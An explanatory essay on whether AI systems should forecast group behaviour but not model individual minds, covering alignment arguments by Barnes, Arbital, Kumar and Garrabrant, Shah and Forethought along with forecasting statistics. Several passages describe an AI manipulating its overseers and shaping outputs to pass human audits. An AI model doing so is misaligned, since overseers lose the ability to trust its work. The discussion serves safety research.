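# Forecasting populations versus modelling individual minds as a boundary for risky AI capability

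## The proposed boundary and the reasons for it

One proposal for safer AI is that developers build systems that forecast what people will do from statistics about groups, but hold back the ability to model the minds of particular people, on the grounds that manipulating someone depends on knowing how that person thinks. In politics, for example, the boundary would separate an analyst's estimate of how many voters will switch party over the next few years from a lobbyist's attempt to work out what would make one named official, who has voted against a bill twice, vote for it next month.

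The analyst can forecast a lot by counting. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes estimates that about 5 per cent of Americans moved from leaning Republican to leaning Democratic, or the reverse, between 2011 and 2017. If the next six years are similar, about 100,000 people in an electorate of two million will switch, and the analyst can predict this without knowing who they are or what they think. That number is almost useless to the lobbyist, who has to consider what this official believes the bill would do, what she wants from the rest of her career, whom she is afraid of offending, and whether a word from an old colleague would move her more than a poll.

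### The basic terms

The analyst's 5 per cent is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of comparable cases. Forecasters call that group the *reference class*. A *population model* predicts totals, averages or frequencies in a group without singling out any member. An *individual model* predicts what one identified person will do, using information about that person. The lobbyist needs an individual model that includes beliefs and fears. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their actions from those states.

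*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is persuading, and so is a swindler. *Manipulation* is the unfair kind, but definitions of it differ. On one definition, people manipulate others by deceiving them. A lobbyist who shows an official a forged poll manipulates her, and so does one who strings together true statements to leave a false impression. On another definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to judge for herself. This includes a lobbyist who says only true things but picks a night when the official is exhausted and grieving to say them, which the first definition leaves out. But the second definition does not easily cover the forged poll, since an alert official who reads it carefully is judging well from bad evidence.

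A restriction on AI would have to cover both deception and attempts to bypass a person's judgement. A deceiver has to know which false claim people will believe, while someone who wants to bypass a person's judgement has to know where it is weak. Neither obviously requires facts about one particular person, since many people fall for the same forgery and most judge badly when they are exhausted.

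Without formally defining manipulation, Barnes contrasts training a system to persuade with training it to explain correctly. She treats the gap between the two as a special case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. She worries that even a company with no bad intent will tend to get a system that tells customers what they want to hear if it trains on naive customer feedback.

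### Two distinctions in one phrase

"Aggregate versus individual" combines two distinctions, one between predicting one person and predicting many, and the other between predictions that consider people's minds and those that don't. The official's vote obscures this because her case differs from the analyst's in both respects, since she is one person and the lobbyist is thinking about her mind. Either difference can occur without the other. A *behavioural model* links circumstances to actions without representing beliefs, goals or feelings. A *mental-state model* explains or predicts actions through beliefs, goals or feelings, whether of one person or of people in general.

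| | A group, or people in general | One identified person |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Crime rates: how many burglaries a city will record next year | A credit score: how likely this borrower is to miss payments |
| **Mental states** | What usually convinces voters: which fears and hopes an appeal should address | An opponent's plan: what this rival believes, wants and intends to do |

A credit score is about as individual as a prediction can be, and a lender can compute it without a thought about what the borrower wants. A campaign's handbook on what convinces voters singles nobody out, and it is about minds from the first page to the last. The opponent's plan belongs to *opponent modelling*, which means estimating how a particular adversary will act in order to choose the best reply. (Opponent modelling need not involve the mind at all. A poker program that only counts how often a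 certain player folds belongs with the credit score.)

So the proposal clearly permits the crime rate and holds back the opponent's plan. How it should treat the other two cells, the credit score and the campaign handbook, depends on whether the danger comes from knowing individuals or from knowing minds. That choice is easy to miss when the boundary is described as "aggregate versus individual".

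How a model is used is a separate question, because anyone can use a model from any of the four cells to predict behaviour or to influence it. A journalist and the lobbyist might build the same model of the official, the journalist to report how she will vote and the lobbyist to change her vote. A lender can use a credit score to turn someone down or to find people desperate enough to accept a terrible loan.

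Barnes guesses that much of being good at persuading most people comes down to standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of shared identity and empathy, which would put it in the campaign handbook's cell. She also says that someone with detailed information on how a person's beliefs fit together can target that person better. She mentions no personal data in her test for "highly competent" AI persuasion, in which someone who talks to an AI, knowing that it may lie and fake its evidence, has about a 50% chance of coming to trust it above other sources for the next few days. In her two milder cases, a companion and an assistant that people use for months, the AI is fitted to one individual. *Personalisation*, adapting a message to information about its recipient, may or may not add much to the standard tactics, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

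The reasons for the boundary come from two bodies of argument that developed separately, one against AI modelling human minds, or at least against modelling them in much detail, and one for making AI better at forecasting. Neither alone implies a boundary between populations and individuals.

### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some permitted class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when scientists thought it disreputable to talk about what goes on inside people's heads. The hope is that an AI that understands materials and technology extremely well, but minds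 only crudely, could still achieve something enormously important while reducing several dangers at once.

The entry gives five aims for such a design:

- avoiding "mindcrime" when the AI models humans, meaning the mistreatment of simulated people whose simulation is detailed enough for them to suffer;
- not modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, since a hostile one might gain some influence over an AI that reasons about it closely;
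- avoiding manipulation of the programmers;
- avoiding mindcrime in the AI's own internal processes;
- making self-improvement somewhat harder for the AI to reach.

Only one of the five is about manipulation, and the potential victims in that one are the AI's own programmers, not the general public.

Arbital acknowledges that the design might need many safeguards. One is a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. It would have to cover every hypothesis the AI could consider, resist loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to think with. A similar test would have to screen the AI's subprograms and its changes to itself. The designers would also need a permitted class of human models that are clearly not sentient, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human. (The programmers might be a special case, with the AI allowed a richer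 model of their intentions that is still too poor for manipulating them.) The designers would need a way to detect attempts to model a distant civilisation and either stop them or remove the incentive. All these exclusions would have to survive the AI's reflection on itself.

The requirement that affects forecasting is the one to detect human modelling, because the entry extends it to models of anything that humans partly affect, such as crime rates, vote shares, wheat prices and vaccine uptake. A genie that forecast elections would trigger its own detector on every question. Its designers would then have to decide whether to permit statistical summaries. They plausibly could, since a table of frequencies cannot suffer and gives the AI little information about how to fool a programmer. Population forecasting is therefore compatible with the genie. But the genie's restriction concerns detail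 about minds, so it separates the rows of the table above more than the columns. A credit score would probably be permitted, while a sufficiently detailed model of general psychology might not be, even if it named no one.

The entry sketches two ways to build such an AI. In one, a cleanly designed AI, possibly one that can modify itself, detects when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds and routes it to the permitted models. In the other, the AI runs known algorithms, does not improve itself, and has been shaped by its builders to have little skill at modelling people. Human monitors could then approve each new subject before the AI takes it up, but checking each one by hand would be impractical if the AI tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second.

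Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented sceptically under Arbital's entry. He could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this too improbable to deserve attention until more urgent work ran out. First, he would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for safety. They would do so only if their group or the world were very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. Second, he doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. Such a bug would indicate a serious underlying fault that would probably cause harm in some other way.

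The first objection is somewhat weaker against the population boundary, because a system allowed to forecast epidemics and elections loses much less than one barred from nearly all reasoning about people. The second depends on who is doing the manipulating. Christiano was thinking of an AI that turns on its makers. If a campaign or government uses an obedient AI to manipulate other people, the AI has no hidden fault to find, and withholding an ability could help even when control works perfectly.

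### Human models and independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) asked researchers to put more effort into safe AI designs that don't use models of humans. They defined human models broadly, to include models that a system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and models that imitate human thought for other purposes. Their central example is a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

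Their first argument concerns checking an AI's work. Suppose engineers want a very capable AI to design a new city's mass transit system, but are not sure the AI is safe. They run it in isolation on data from a fake city, then on stranger fake data to see whether it copes. It produces reasonable-looking designs, with metrics and arguments to support them. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

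Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether engineers can trust a transit design that looks good to them depends a good deal on whether the system that produced it models humans. A design from a system that does not model humans probably looks good because it is good, but a system that does may have shaped its design partly around what engineers approve of. The error can only make a design look better than it is, because the trial relies on human judgement and no independent measure of good transit is available.

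Bayes' rule shows how much a system's knowledge of its inspectors can weaken an inspection. Let *g* be the share of the system's possible designs that are good, *a* the chance that a good design looks good, and *b* the chance that a bad one does. Then the chance that a good-looking design is good is *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*). With invented figures of *g* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9, this chance is about 0.79 if one bad design in ten looks good. If the system knows enough about its inspectors that six bad designs in ten look good, the chance drops to about 0.39, even though the inspectors do the same work.

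When a system models humans, the engineers lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. The system's outputs and the auditors' verdicts then share more *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. An examiner has the same problem with a student who revised from past exam papers. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug the system until its designs stop looking odd are also slowly selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not inside every computation.

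The second argument assumes that the first very advanced AI will contain mistakes. Its makers will aim at one design and get a slightly different one, so they should want nearby designs to be safe too. The most important claim for the boundary is that, in the space of possible designs, a system that models humans accurately is close to one that manipulates them. With a good psychological model, a system can predict which errors people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. If the system is faulty, it can use this knowledge against its overseers, whereas a faulty system without such a model would first have to acquire the knowledge.

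They add that a mistake as simple as a reversed sign does more harm in a system whose goal refers to human preferences than in one that solves puzzles, and that third parties could influence a system designed to promote human values by threatening what people value. They also mention mindcrime and the chance that a system which predicts people will develop agent-like parts, though they think human modelling raises that last risk only slightly.

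Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to make good use of a system without human models, because human preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful. Turning a vague request into a correct specification seems to require some model of the person who made it, and human-like thinking may perform best on some tasks. Human models can also be implicit. The transit system's specification can hardly avoid including information about the people who ride it, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not decisive, and they advise developers to decide early whether to use human models, because in their view human modelling should be done very well or not at all.

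The last of these concessions matters for forecasting because a base rate of burglary or party-switching is a fact about human beings. In the paper's broad sense of the term, a population forecaster therefore already has a kind of human model. The paper also suggests that an AI that learns in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. Today's AI forecasters are mostly language models, which learn from human text, so "holding back" the ability to model minds in them would mean suppressing something that training has probably already produced.

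### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was at DeepMind by 2021, answered these arguments in written comments and then in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February of that year. He agreed with the argument about manipulation but was unconvinced by most of the others. He wrote that less independent audits raise the risk, but far less than getting the basic alignment scheme wrong does. He also argued that an audit checks whether the system acts as people prefer, so a system that passes must have some information about those preferences, which is a human model of a kind. He did not find the reversed-sign story compelling because it assumes that engineers give an optimiser a fixed description of human values and can never correct it.

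Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models would make AI less useful. People want only a tiny part of what an AI could do, and each bit of information about what they want halves the range of possibilities. The most useful systems are those that take in and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems understand people well enough to model them. Shah thought avoiding human models was feasible only if the world coordinated strongly or if one developer got far enough ahead to accept a less useful system.

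In the conversation, Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and less on the source of its training feedback. An AI that does physics will learn mostly about physics, even with people in the loop, while one that does sales or marketing will learn about people however its developers train it. He was happy to steer AI towards tasks like physics and away from tasks like marketing. Garrabrant persuaded him that feedback on *how* a system reasons carries more information about the humans who give it than feedback on its results does. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) and hardly change it in a marketing system.

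Shah also thought that an AI's lack of human models would stop keeping it safe once it became intelligent enough. A system that is somewhat smarter than people but knows little about them will probably fail if it tries to trick them. But a vastly smarter one with its own goals has a reason to learn about them, and could do so quickly.

Garrabrant said that the 2019 paper had not conveyed his real reason. He thought some reasoning about humans was safe, but that it was very hard to separate from the dangerous kind, and easier to separate both from reasoning about, say, transistors. He wanted a boundary that kept all the bad behaviour outside and enough good behaviour inside to make it worth having. He was worried about how similar the safe and dangerous kinds would look to an observer. Someone watching a powerful system's internals might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about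 people, but have no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

This is awkward for the population boundary. Garrabrant's boundary puts all reasoning about people on the risky side. A boundary between forecasting populations and modelling individuals divides reasoning about people, which is where he expected observers to fail. His argument supports the proposal only if observers can tell group statistics from models of minds as easily as they can tell physics from models of minds. That seems right for a table of base rates, but it is much less clear for a language model that produces a base rate by thinking about why people commit burglary. On Shah's scale, forecasting human affairs presumably falls between physics and marketing, at a point that varies with the question.

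### The case for better forecasting

The other half of the proposal rests on what good forecasts could do. Lukas Finnveden makes the case in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people and institutions come to know things. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes, because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover but many underestimate the danger. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that danger. He likewise thinks most powerful people would prevent human extinction if they saw it coming.

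He also argues that early effort may have lasting effects. People who reason badly have trouble recognising better methods of reasoning, so both poor and good epistemics can become entrenched. Finnveden therefore wants AI's epistemic abilities to advance faster than its other abilities, especially the dangerous ones. He favours projects such as forecasting benchmarks and systems that write forecasting questions and later settle them automatically, which would produce a lot of data for training and testing.

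His contrasts, however, differ from the one between populations and individuals. He wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things relative to its skill at persuading them of anything, and he cites an evaluation in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths. He also wants it to be good at understanding and predicting the world relative to building new technologies. He gives four reasons for thinking that these two abilities are separable: building usually offers better feedback from experiment, lends itself more to exact mathematical models, divides more neatly into specialised parts, and suffers less from political bias. Finally, he wants developers to be better able to use an AI's knowledge for their goals than the AI is to use it for its own.

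These contrasts divide capabilities differently from the four cells. Persuading the official of something true might take a very good model of her mind, and Finnveden would count that as the right kind of persuasion. His list of "understanding" tasks includes both forecasting and geopolitical strategy, and geopolitical strategy seems hard to do without thinking about what particular leaders believe and want. He also suspects, but is not confident, that favouring understanding over building is good.

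Forethought has since developed the argument that epistemics are self-reinforcing and added a list of threats, including propaganda that AI tailors closely to its audience. Microtargeting, or personalising messages for narrow audiences at scale, is already common and has no sharp boundary with legitimate communication. Forethought comes close to both halves of the proposal, since it wants more forecasting and fears tailored persuasion, but it does not separate the two by whether the AI models a population or an individual.

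The tools in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) show why such a split would be difficult. The first, "ambient superforecasting", would give anyone an estimate of superforecaster quality in reply to an ordinary question. The original superforecasters were roughly the top 2 per cent of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015. The tool would look up reference classes, search for relevant information, perhaps including the user's private data, and return a probability. Most of that falls on the permitted side of the boundary. The second tool would simulate a scenario hundreds of times, with the AI role-playing each key actor's decisions. The third would keep a database of facts and inferences about organisations and people. When a user clicked on any reported statement, it would show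 the speaker's likely incentives.

A boundary that held back models of particular minds would leave the first tool mostly intact, severely limit the third, and limit the second wherever the actors are real people. Forethought proposes no such boundary. It calls all three tools double-edged and warns that those who can afford the strongest foresight might use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. It hopes wide distribution will counter this, because exploiting what others don't know gets harder when many people have the same analysis. On that view, part of the defence is a public that can see through the lobbyist, which requires a model of what he wants.

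## How forecasting from reference classes works

The proposed boundary would still let AI systems forecast populations, which is largely a matter of counting. For example, a forecaster can make a reasonable estimate of whether a prime minister will still be in office in three months by finding out how often leaders in a similar position have left office within that time, without knowing anything about her personally.

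### From a count to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, such as prime ministers of coalition governments who have served at least a year. Each condition he adds makes the members more like the case he is forecasting but leaves fewer of them to count. He should choose the class before looking at the outcomes, or he will be tempted to pick whichever class gives the answer he expected.

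Suppose he then counts 120 such leaders, of whom 18 left office within a year (the figures are invented). The base rate is 18/120, or 15 per cent. He needs a rule for awkward cases, such as a leader who died or one who lost an election and stayed on as caretaker. He also has to include the leaders who stayed in office, although the ones who fell dramatically come to mind first.

Raw frequencies from small samples can be poor forecasts. If none of five leaders had left, the raw frequency would put the chance of departure at zero. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary departure and one imaginary survival, so that *k* departures among *n* leaders give an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For none out of five, the estimate is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The correction makes little difference in larger samples. With 18 departures among 120 leaders, it gives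 (18 + 1)/(120 + 2), or 15.6 per cent, compared with a raw frequency of 15 per cent.

Laplace's rule follows from Bayes' rule if the forecaster starts by assuming that every base rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Forecasters usually have more information than that, and can use the rate in a broader class as a starting point. Suppose one of the three leaders in a narrow class left, while the departure rate in the broader class is 15 per cent. A forecaster might treat the broader class as 20 imaginary cases, three of them departures, and estimate (1 + 3)/(3 + 20), or about 17 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under Laplace's rule.

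The 15 per cent figure covers a year, so he has to convert it to the three months in the question. If a leader who is still in office always faces the same risk of leaving (a *constant hazard*), the year can be split into four equally risky quarters, and the chance of leaving in any one of them is 1 − 0.85^(1/4), about 4 per cent. Dividing 15 by four gives nearly the same answer, but this kind of shortcut greatly overestimates the chance over long periods. For five years, multiplying 15 by five gives 75 per cent, while the proper formula, 1 − 0.85^5, gives 56. A constant hazard is a poor assumption for politicians because they tend to leave around elections. If an election falls within the three months, he should count leaders who faced one that soon.

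Finally, he adjusts for what is special about this case. Suppose a coalition partner has just threatened to quit, and such threats were three times as common in quarters when a leader fell as in other quarters. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, so 1 to 24 becomes 3 to 24, or about 11 per cent. If he had defined the class as leaders under threat from a partner, the base rate would already include the effect of the threat, and adjusting for it would count the same evidence twice.

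This last step matters for the boundary because the multiplier of three can come from either kind of model. If it comes from another count, the whole procedure remains a behavioural model. But forecasters often have no such count, so they guess the multiplier by asking what the coalition partner wants and whether he is bluffing. The arithmetic is the same, but one of its inputs then comes from a mental-state model.

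### Why totals are predictable when members are not

Suppose 10,000 people (*N*) each have a 15 per cent chance (*p*) of moving house next year, and each decides independently. The expected number of movers is *Np* = 1,500, and the standard deviation, the typical size of a miss, is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), about 36. In about 95 per cent of cases the total will fall between 1,430 and 1,570. The forecaster still cannot tell which people will move, because each person's chance is the same 15 per cent.

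The total is predictable because people who move unexpectedly are mostly offset by people who unexpectedly stay. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of people, but the typical error grows only with the square root of that number, so the typical error falls from 24 per cent of the expected total for 100 people to 2.4 per cent for 10,000.

That calculation treats the 15 per cent as exact. If a forecaster estimated it from 120 cases, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, or about 330 movers in a population of 10,000. That is nine times the variation due to chance. Forecasting for more people doesn't reduce this error. The forecaster needs more or better cases to estimate the rate from.

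The forecast total can also be accurate when people have different chances of moving. If half the people have a 5 per cent chance and the other half 25 per cent, the expected total is still 1,500. The forecaster could predict the total accurately every year without discovering that the two halves differ.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. People copy, persuade and employ one another, and a recession affects many of them at once. If the correlation between any two people is *ρ*, the variance of the total rises by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. A correlation of 0.01, far too small to notice between two neighbours, raises the standard deviation from 36 to about 360. The share who move then keeps a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, however large the population. For the 100,000 party-switchers expected among two million voters, the typical error would be about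 300 if voters switched independently, but about 44,000 with a correlation of 0.01.

When people strongly influence one another, the average can be misleading. In most years hardly any of a bank's depositors withdraw everything, but in a bank run nearly all of them try to, so a long-run average of 15 per cent would not describe either kind of year.

### Correlations that change sign

A forecaster who knows a group's statistics can still be wrong about its members, even about whether two traits are positively or negatively related. W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used data from the 1930 US census on about 97 million people aged ten and over. About 10 per cent of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3 per cent of people born in the country. But states with a higher percentage of foreign-born people tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

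| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

The usual explanation for the reversal is that immigrants had settled mostly in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. Someone with only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that an immigrant was less likely to be illiterate than a native-born neighbour.

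State percentages do not reveal how two characteristics overlap. If 10 per cent of a state's people are foreign-born and 10 per cent are illiterate, the two groups could be the same people or have nobody in common. Robinson showed that the correlation among individuals, *r*, combines the correlation between areas, *r*ₑ, with the average correlation inside areas, *r*_w:

*r* = *η*ₓ*η*ᵧ*r*ₑ + √(1 − *η*ₓ²) √(1 − *η*ᵧ²) *r*_w

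Here each *η* measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by area. A forecaster with only area data knows *r*ₑ but cannot calculate *r*_w. Sociologists had been using area correlations because they lacked individual ones, and Robinson concluded that this substitution was invalid.

Researchers later named the mistake the *ecological fallacy*. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county data to explain infant deaths, demonstrates it with sixteen invented individuals in four groups. The two variables correlate at 0.998 across the group means but at −0.072 across the individuals.

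The main reply to Robinson is that his arithmetic was right but people drew the wrong lesson from it. Harvard Medical School reported that a team at the Harvard School of Public Health, which reanalysed his data in 2009, thought researchers had come to put too much weight on individual-level data. Where people live can affect what happens to them, for example through the schools their state provides, and data on individuals alone will miss this. Statisticians now often use *multilevel models*, which estimate the effects of people's own characteristics and of their surroundings together. These models require data on individuals, so a forecaster who has only totals can't use them.

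### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested whether rich data on individuals could solve the problem. They used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had kept back.

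The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, and scored them by *R*², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams made large errors for the same unusual children and evicted families.

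An *R*² of 0.05 is low. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 15 per cent, a well-calibrated model with that score would give individuals probabilities that typically differ from 15 per cent by only about 8 percentage points.

Salganik and colleagues warned that their result covered six outcomes in one study. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended it to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Scales that combined several answers (median 0.06) were somewhat more predictable than single answers (median 0.02), presumably because noise cancels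 across one person's answers much as it does across people.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. One boy had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but an actual one of 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games until his mother found out, and nobody could have recorded this when he was nine.

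Lundberg and colleagues point out that a prediction about a person is really an estimate of the average outcome among everyone who looks the same in the data. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

- *irreducible error*, the variation among people who look the same, which a better algorithm cannot remove;
- *learning error*, the gap between the model's estimate of the group's average and the true average.

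Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it also divides people into smaller groups, with fewer cases to learn from in each. The forecaster choosing a class of prime ministers had the same difficulty.

Data on more people would reduce learning error, and Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had a very large dataset for *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*. They ran a challenge to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One version used official records on nearly six million people, 15 per cent of whom had a child in that time. The best model identified 64 per cent of these parents, and 55 per cent of the people it picked did have a child. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.59. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated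 that even perfect knowledge of people's plans would give a score of only 0.88 to 0.96.

The other version used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and its best model scored 0.76. Parents were more common in the survey, which raises the score, but it was still 0.63 after correcting for this. Much of the advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children, which official records don't contain. So a small amount of information about individuals' intentions was at least as useful for prediction as 25 years of records on the whole population.

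Language models have not clearly changed this. Entrants fine-tuned one on the Dutch records, and it scored 0.57. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models, all since surpassed by newer ones, predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models captured the broad patterns but predicted individuals less accurately than ordinary regression did, and they were least accurate for the least satisfied people. But *LifeSentence* (2026) reports competitive predictions from a language model fine-tuned on an ordinary-sized survey.

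These results support the idea that forecasting a population and forecasting its members are different abilities, but they are weaker evidence about manipulation. A manipulator may only need to know how someone will react to the next message, whereas most of the predictions were for outcomes three to six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect that very short horizons, such as a day, may be an exception.

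### Where counting fails

Sometimes there is no agreed reference class. Suppose that 15 per cent of coalition leaders leave within a year, as do 30 per cent of leaders in a recession and 8 per cent of leaders who have won two elections. A prime minister may belong to all three classes. All three rates can be correct, but they don't determine which one to use, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The forecaster can look for leaders who meet all three conditions, but may find only four. A regression can estimate the rate for such leaders, but it requires an assumption about how the conditions combine.

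A change of regime causes errors that are harder to detect. If parliament decides that it can remove a prime minister only by electing a successor in the same vote, the 120 old cases come from a system that no longer exists. The standard error is still 3 points, because it depends only on the number of cases and the rate, not on whether the cases are out of date. A forecast can itself cause such a change if enough people act on it. Using only recent cases helps, but leaves a small sample.

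When there are very few cases, the forecast depends mostly on the smoothing rule. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it, so an event that has not happened in 80 years gets a probability of 1/82, or 1.2 per cent a year. Another respected rule adds half a year of each, and gives 0.6 per cent from the same evidence. To do better, the forecaster has to think about what would cause the event. The causes of a war or a coup include what a handful of people believe and want, so a system that could only count cases would be weakest on those questions.

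## How a model of one mind works

To predict a coup, a forecaster needs some model of the plotters' minds, but he can observe only their actions and has to infer their goals and beliefs. Cognitive scientists describe this inference as planning run backwards, because the observer looks for goals that would explain the actions instead of actions that would achieve a goal.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote this inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

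P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely each goal was before the person acted, and P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every goal he can think of, then scales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives a probability for each goal.

### Reading a bluff

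Suppose a card player has to respond to a large bet from the woman across the table. In this spot 20 per cent of players are bluffing, which means betting on a weak hand in the hope that everyone else folds, and the rest have a strong hand. Bluffers bet large 90 per cent of the time. Players with strong hands do so only 30 per cent of the time, because they would like someone to call. (The figures are invented.)

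Out of 100 such players, 20 are bluffing, and 18 of those bet large. Of the 80 with strong hands, 24 bet large. So 18 of the 42 large bets are bluffs, and her bet raises the probability that she is bluffing from 20 to about 43 per cent. If the pot holds 100 chips and she has bet another 100, he risks 100 to win 200. Assuming that he beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand, calling is worthwhile if she is bluffing more than a third of the time, so he should now call, whereas at 20 per cent he should have folded.

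The same probabilities help him predict her next move. If players bet again half the time after a bluff is called, and 80 per cent of the time with a strong hand, the chance that she bets again is 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.8, or about 67 per cent.

The starting 20 per cent is a base rate. It comes from other players in the same spot, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a base rate of 5 per cent the same bet would raise the probability of a bluff only to 14 per cent, and with 40 per cent it would raise it to 67. The 90 and the 30 may also be counts of what other players do. So although the calculation is about one woman's intentions, the only fact about her in it is that she bet large. (Someone who had played against her for months could replace the 20 per cent with her own bluffing rate.)

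### The assumption of rationality

Using Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions requires P(action | goal), but often nobody has counted how people with a given goal behave. Baker and colleagues instead estimate this probability by assuming that people are approximately rational, meaning that they tend to choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently, given what they believe. An observer who makes this assumption can work out what a person with a certain goal would probably do in a situation the observer has never seen before. The main advantage of a mental-state model over counting is that it doesn't need a reference class of past cases.

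A number, *β*, sets how rational the model assumes people are. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(*β* × the action's expected value). If *β* is zero, people act at random, so their actions give no evidence about their goals. As *β* increases, they become more likely to choose the best action, and when it is very large they almost always do.

The estimated probability of a bluff depends heavily on *β*. Suppose the card player can make only a large bet or a small one. Halving *β* changes the 90 and 30 per cent to 75 and 40, so a large bet raises the probability of a bluff only to 32 per cent. With *β* doubled, a large bet raises it to 61 per cent. Someone who mistakes a careless player for an expert will therefore read too much into her bets.

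To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, paused each animation partway, and asked which goal the alien was pursuing. In mazes where a wall had a gap, if the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached sooner by going through. Of the four models compared, the best match to their ratings was one in which the dot plans fairly efficiently but may change its goal on the way. One of the other three was a simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards.

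### Mistaken beliefs

The maze model has no beliefs, because it assumes that the dot can see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

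The model reaches the same conclusion by working backwards through three steps. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs to fit, and takes an efficient route to the food he wants, given those beliefs. The observer has to infer his beliefs and desires together, because his route depends on both. Walking past the Korean truck could mean that he hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food, and turning back rules out Lebanese.

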